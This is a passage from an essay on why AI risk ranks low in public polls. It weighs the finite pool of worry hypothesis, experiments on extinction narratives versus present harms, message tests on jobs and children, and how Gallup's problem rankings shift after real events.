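The most common reason people gave for disagreeing with the extinction statement was that other problems mattered more. A hypothesis from psychology, the finite pool of worry, might explain why problems compete like this. According to the hypothesis, people have a limited emotional capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. The idea draws on work by Linville and Fischer (1991), and Weber applied it to environmental dangers.

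The 2008 recession seemed to support the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier studies by Whitmarsh and by Weber in which economic trouble displaced concern about climate change. If the hypothesis holds for AI, people struggling to pay their bills would have little worry left for superintelligence, whether it was due in 2027 or 2060.

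The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a much better test, because a huge new worry arrived within weeks. Evensen and colleagues surveyed British residents in April 2019 and surveyed 1,858 of them again in June 2020, during lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, answers did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, a tiny effect (d = 0.09). People even became slightly more convinced that climate change was real.

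Respondents also still ranked climate change highly. Fifty-five percent considered it a bigger threat to the future of the world than COVID-19, and 33% said the reverse. They were almost evenly split on which was the bigger threat to the United Kingdom.

But while people judged climate change about as serious as before, attention to it on Twitter fell by more than half. From March 2019 to February 2020, 0.145% of tweets from the UK contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020, only 0.064% did, while 1.5% contained "covid". However, the questions were about seriousness, which is a judgement of risk, and Evensen and colleagues recommended that later studies measure emotion more directly.

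Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, asked people in the United States, Italy and China about their worry and, separately, their attention, and compared the answers with Twitter and news coverage. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. A large survey that followed Americans over time confirmed the result.

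*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier poster on the project, describes about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020. When a person became more worried about COVID-19, they also tended to worry more about climate change. People also worried more about terrorism where cases were higher, though terrorism is unrelated to the virus. Worry seems to have spread from one danger to another instead of being used up. People saw some similarity between COVID-19 and climate change, but not enough to explain the whole pattern.

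*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed, citing studies in which worry about climate change did decline during the pandemic or armed conflicts. A pandemic may also be an unusual case, because it can make people feel that the world in general is dangerous, which a rise in rents probably doesn't do.

Premise 5 looks different if attention is limited but worry isn't. Answers to an unprompted poll depend on what comes to mind within a few seconds, so they should follow attention more closely than worry. People could then worry more about AI each year without naming it more often, as long as prices and politics dominated the news. Deliberately putting other problems first could have the same result. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes how people under acute pressure may knowingly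 give slower dangers a lower priority for a time, which need not mean they worry about them less.

A low place on Gallup's list isn't evidence that people have a finite pool of worry, because Gallup's question makes problems compete for mentions. Respondents gave about 1.3 answers each in September, so when more people named one problem, fewer were likely to name another, even if nobody's feelings about that other problem had changed.

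### Extinction stories and present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often similarly argue that talk of doomsday distracts people from harms AI does now, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They would probably be right if people had a small, fixed capacity to worry about AI.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments between February and June 2024, one group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

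People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, they also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. The third experiment found a smaller increase, which was no longer significant after a correction for the many tests the researchers ran. If people had a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's risks, their concern about present harms should have fallen.

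One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after the correction. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not replicate this, and its estimate was 0.11 points in the opposite direction.

In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones within ten years. They rated the two as about equally serious if they occurred. So the extinction headlines made extinction seem more possible without making it people's main concern about AI.

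This is good evidence against a fixed pool of concern within AI, but weaker evidence about whether AI competes with other political issues. A person who reads about extinction might keep caring about biased algorithms without ranking AI above health care. Hoes and Gilardi also asked how important other societal issues were, which would test premise 5 more directly, but their article reports only the results for AI risks. Like most polls on the subject, the experiments measured judgements about capability, likelihood and impact rather than how worried people felt.

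Institutions may also be less able than individuals to attend to several risks at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against simple distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislative committee with time for only one AI hearing has to choose between extinction and bias, even if the voters who elected its members care about both.

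### Jobs and children against extinction

Perhaps AI ranks low because people hear about it mainly as a threat to the species, when they would respond better to something that affects them more directly. The main evidence for this is *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which found that messages about jobs and children did best and messages about extinction did worst. Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them in October 2025. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

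With this method, as with Gallup's question, people can't call everything important. That is a big advantage over asking them to rate each message. A message's theme mattered more than its wording. Most groups ranked extinction last or second to last, though 18-to-24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six.

But a test like this measures only relative appeal. Extinction messages could persuade many people and still finish last if the messages about jobs persuaded more. Three messages are also a small sample for a whole theme. A single message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health, so different extinction messages might have done better. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, and they wanted to learn which messages would mobilise people. That gave them a reason to choose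 messages carefully, but they also argue in the paper for a strategy built on jobs and children.

The winning themes haven't pushed AI up Gallup's list either. If fear of losing work to AI were becoming a national priority, it should appear under technology or unemployment, and both stood at 1% in September. The researchers' focus groups suggest a reason. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat from AI as a political matter, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

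Blue Rose Research found more support for political action. Nearly 60% preferred helping workers who lose their jobs to AI over giving technology companies incentives to innovate, according to Gizmodo, and nearly four in five were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers. But these were prompted questions, so the answers show the same combination of high concern and low rank as the polls on extinction.

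Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, changed public opinion and policy, which suggests that people can respond to warnings about extinction. But they argue that viewers could picture a nuclear war because they had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. This is close to Weber's argument about experience, and it implies that AI ranks low as a national problem more because nobody has seen anything like an AI catastrophe than because extinction is too big a subject.

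### Events and forecasts

Gallup's list can change quickly. The share of Americans naming war in the Middle East as the most important problem rose from less than 0.5% in February 2026 to 5% in March and 8% in April. Mentions of fuel prices rose from below 0.5% to 4% between February and May. The largest change in recent decades came with the financial crisis, when the share naming any economic problem rose from 16% in December 2006 to 86% in February 2009.

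People can also stop naming an issue as a priority while the dispute over it continues. AP-NORC found that 2% of respondents named abortion or women's rights as a priority in 2020, before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. The share was 16% in December 2024 and 4% a year later.

In all these cases, people were reacting to something that had happened, often something they could see in their bank account or on the news every night. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), a study of 107 countries, similarly concluded that people's daily experiences and perceptions shaped what they named as their country's main problem more than outside indicators did.

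A short timeline is a forecast that something may happen soon, and the polls contain no clear example of a forecast alone pushing a problem up the list. AI agents did break into real computer systems in 2026, but most people felt no effect, and technology was still at 1% in September.
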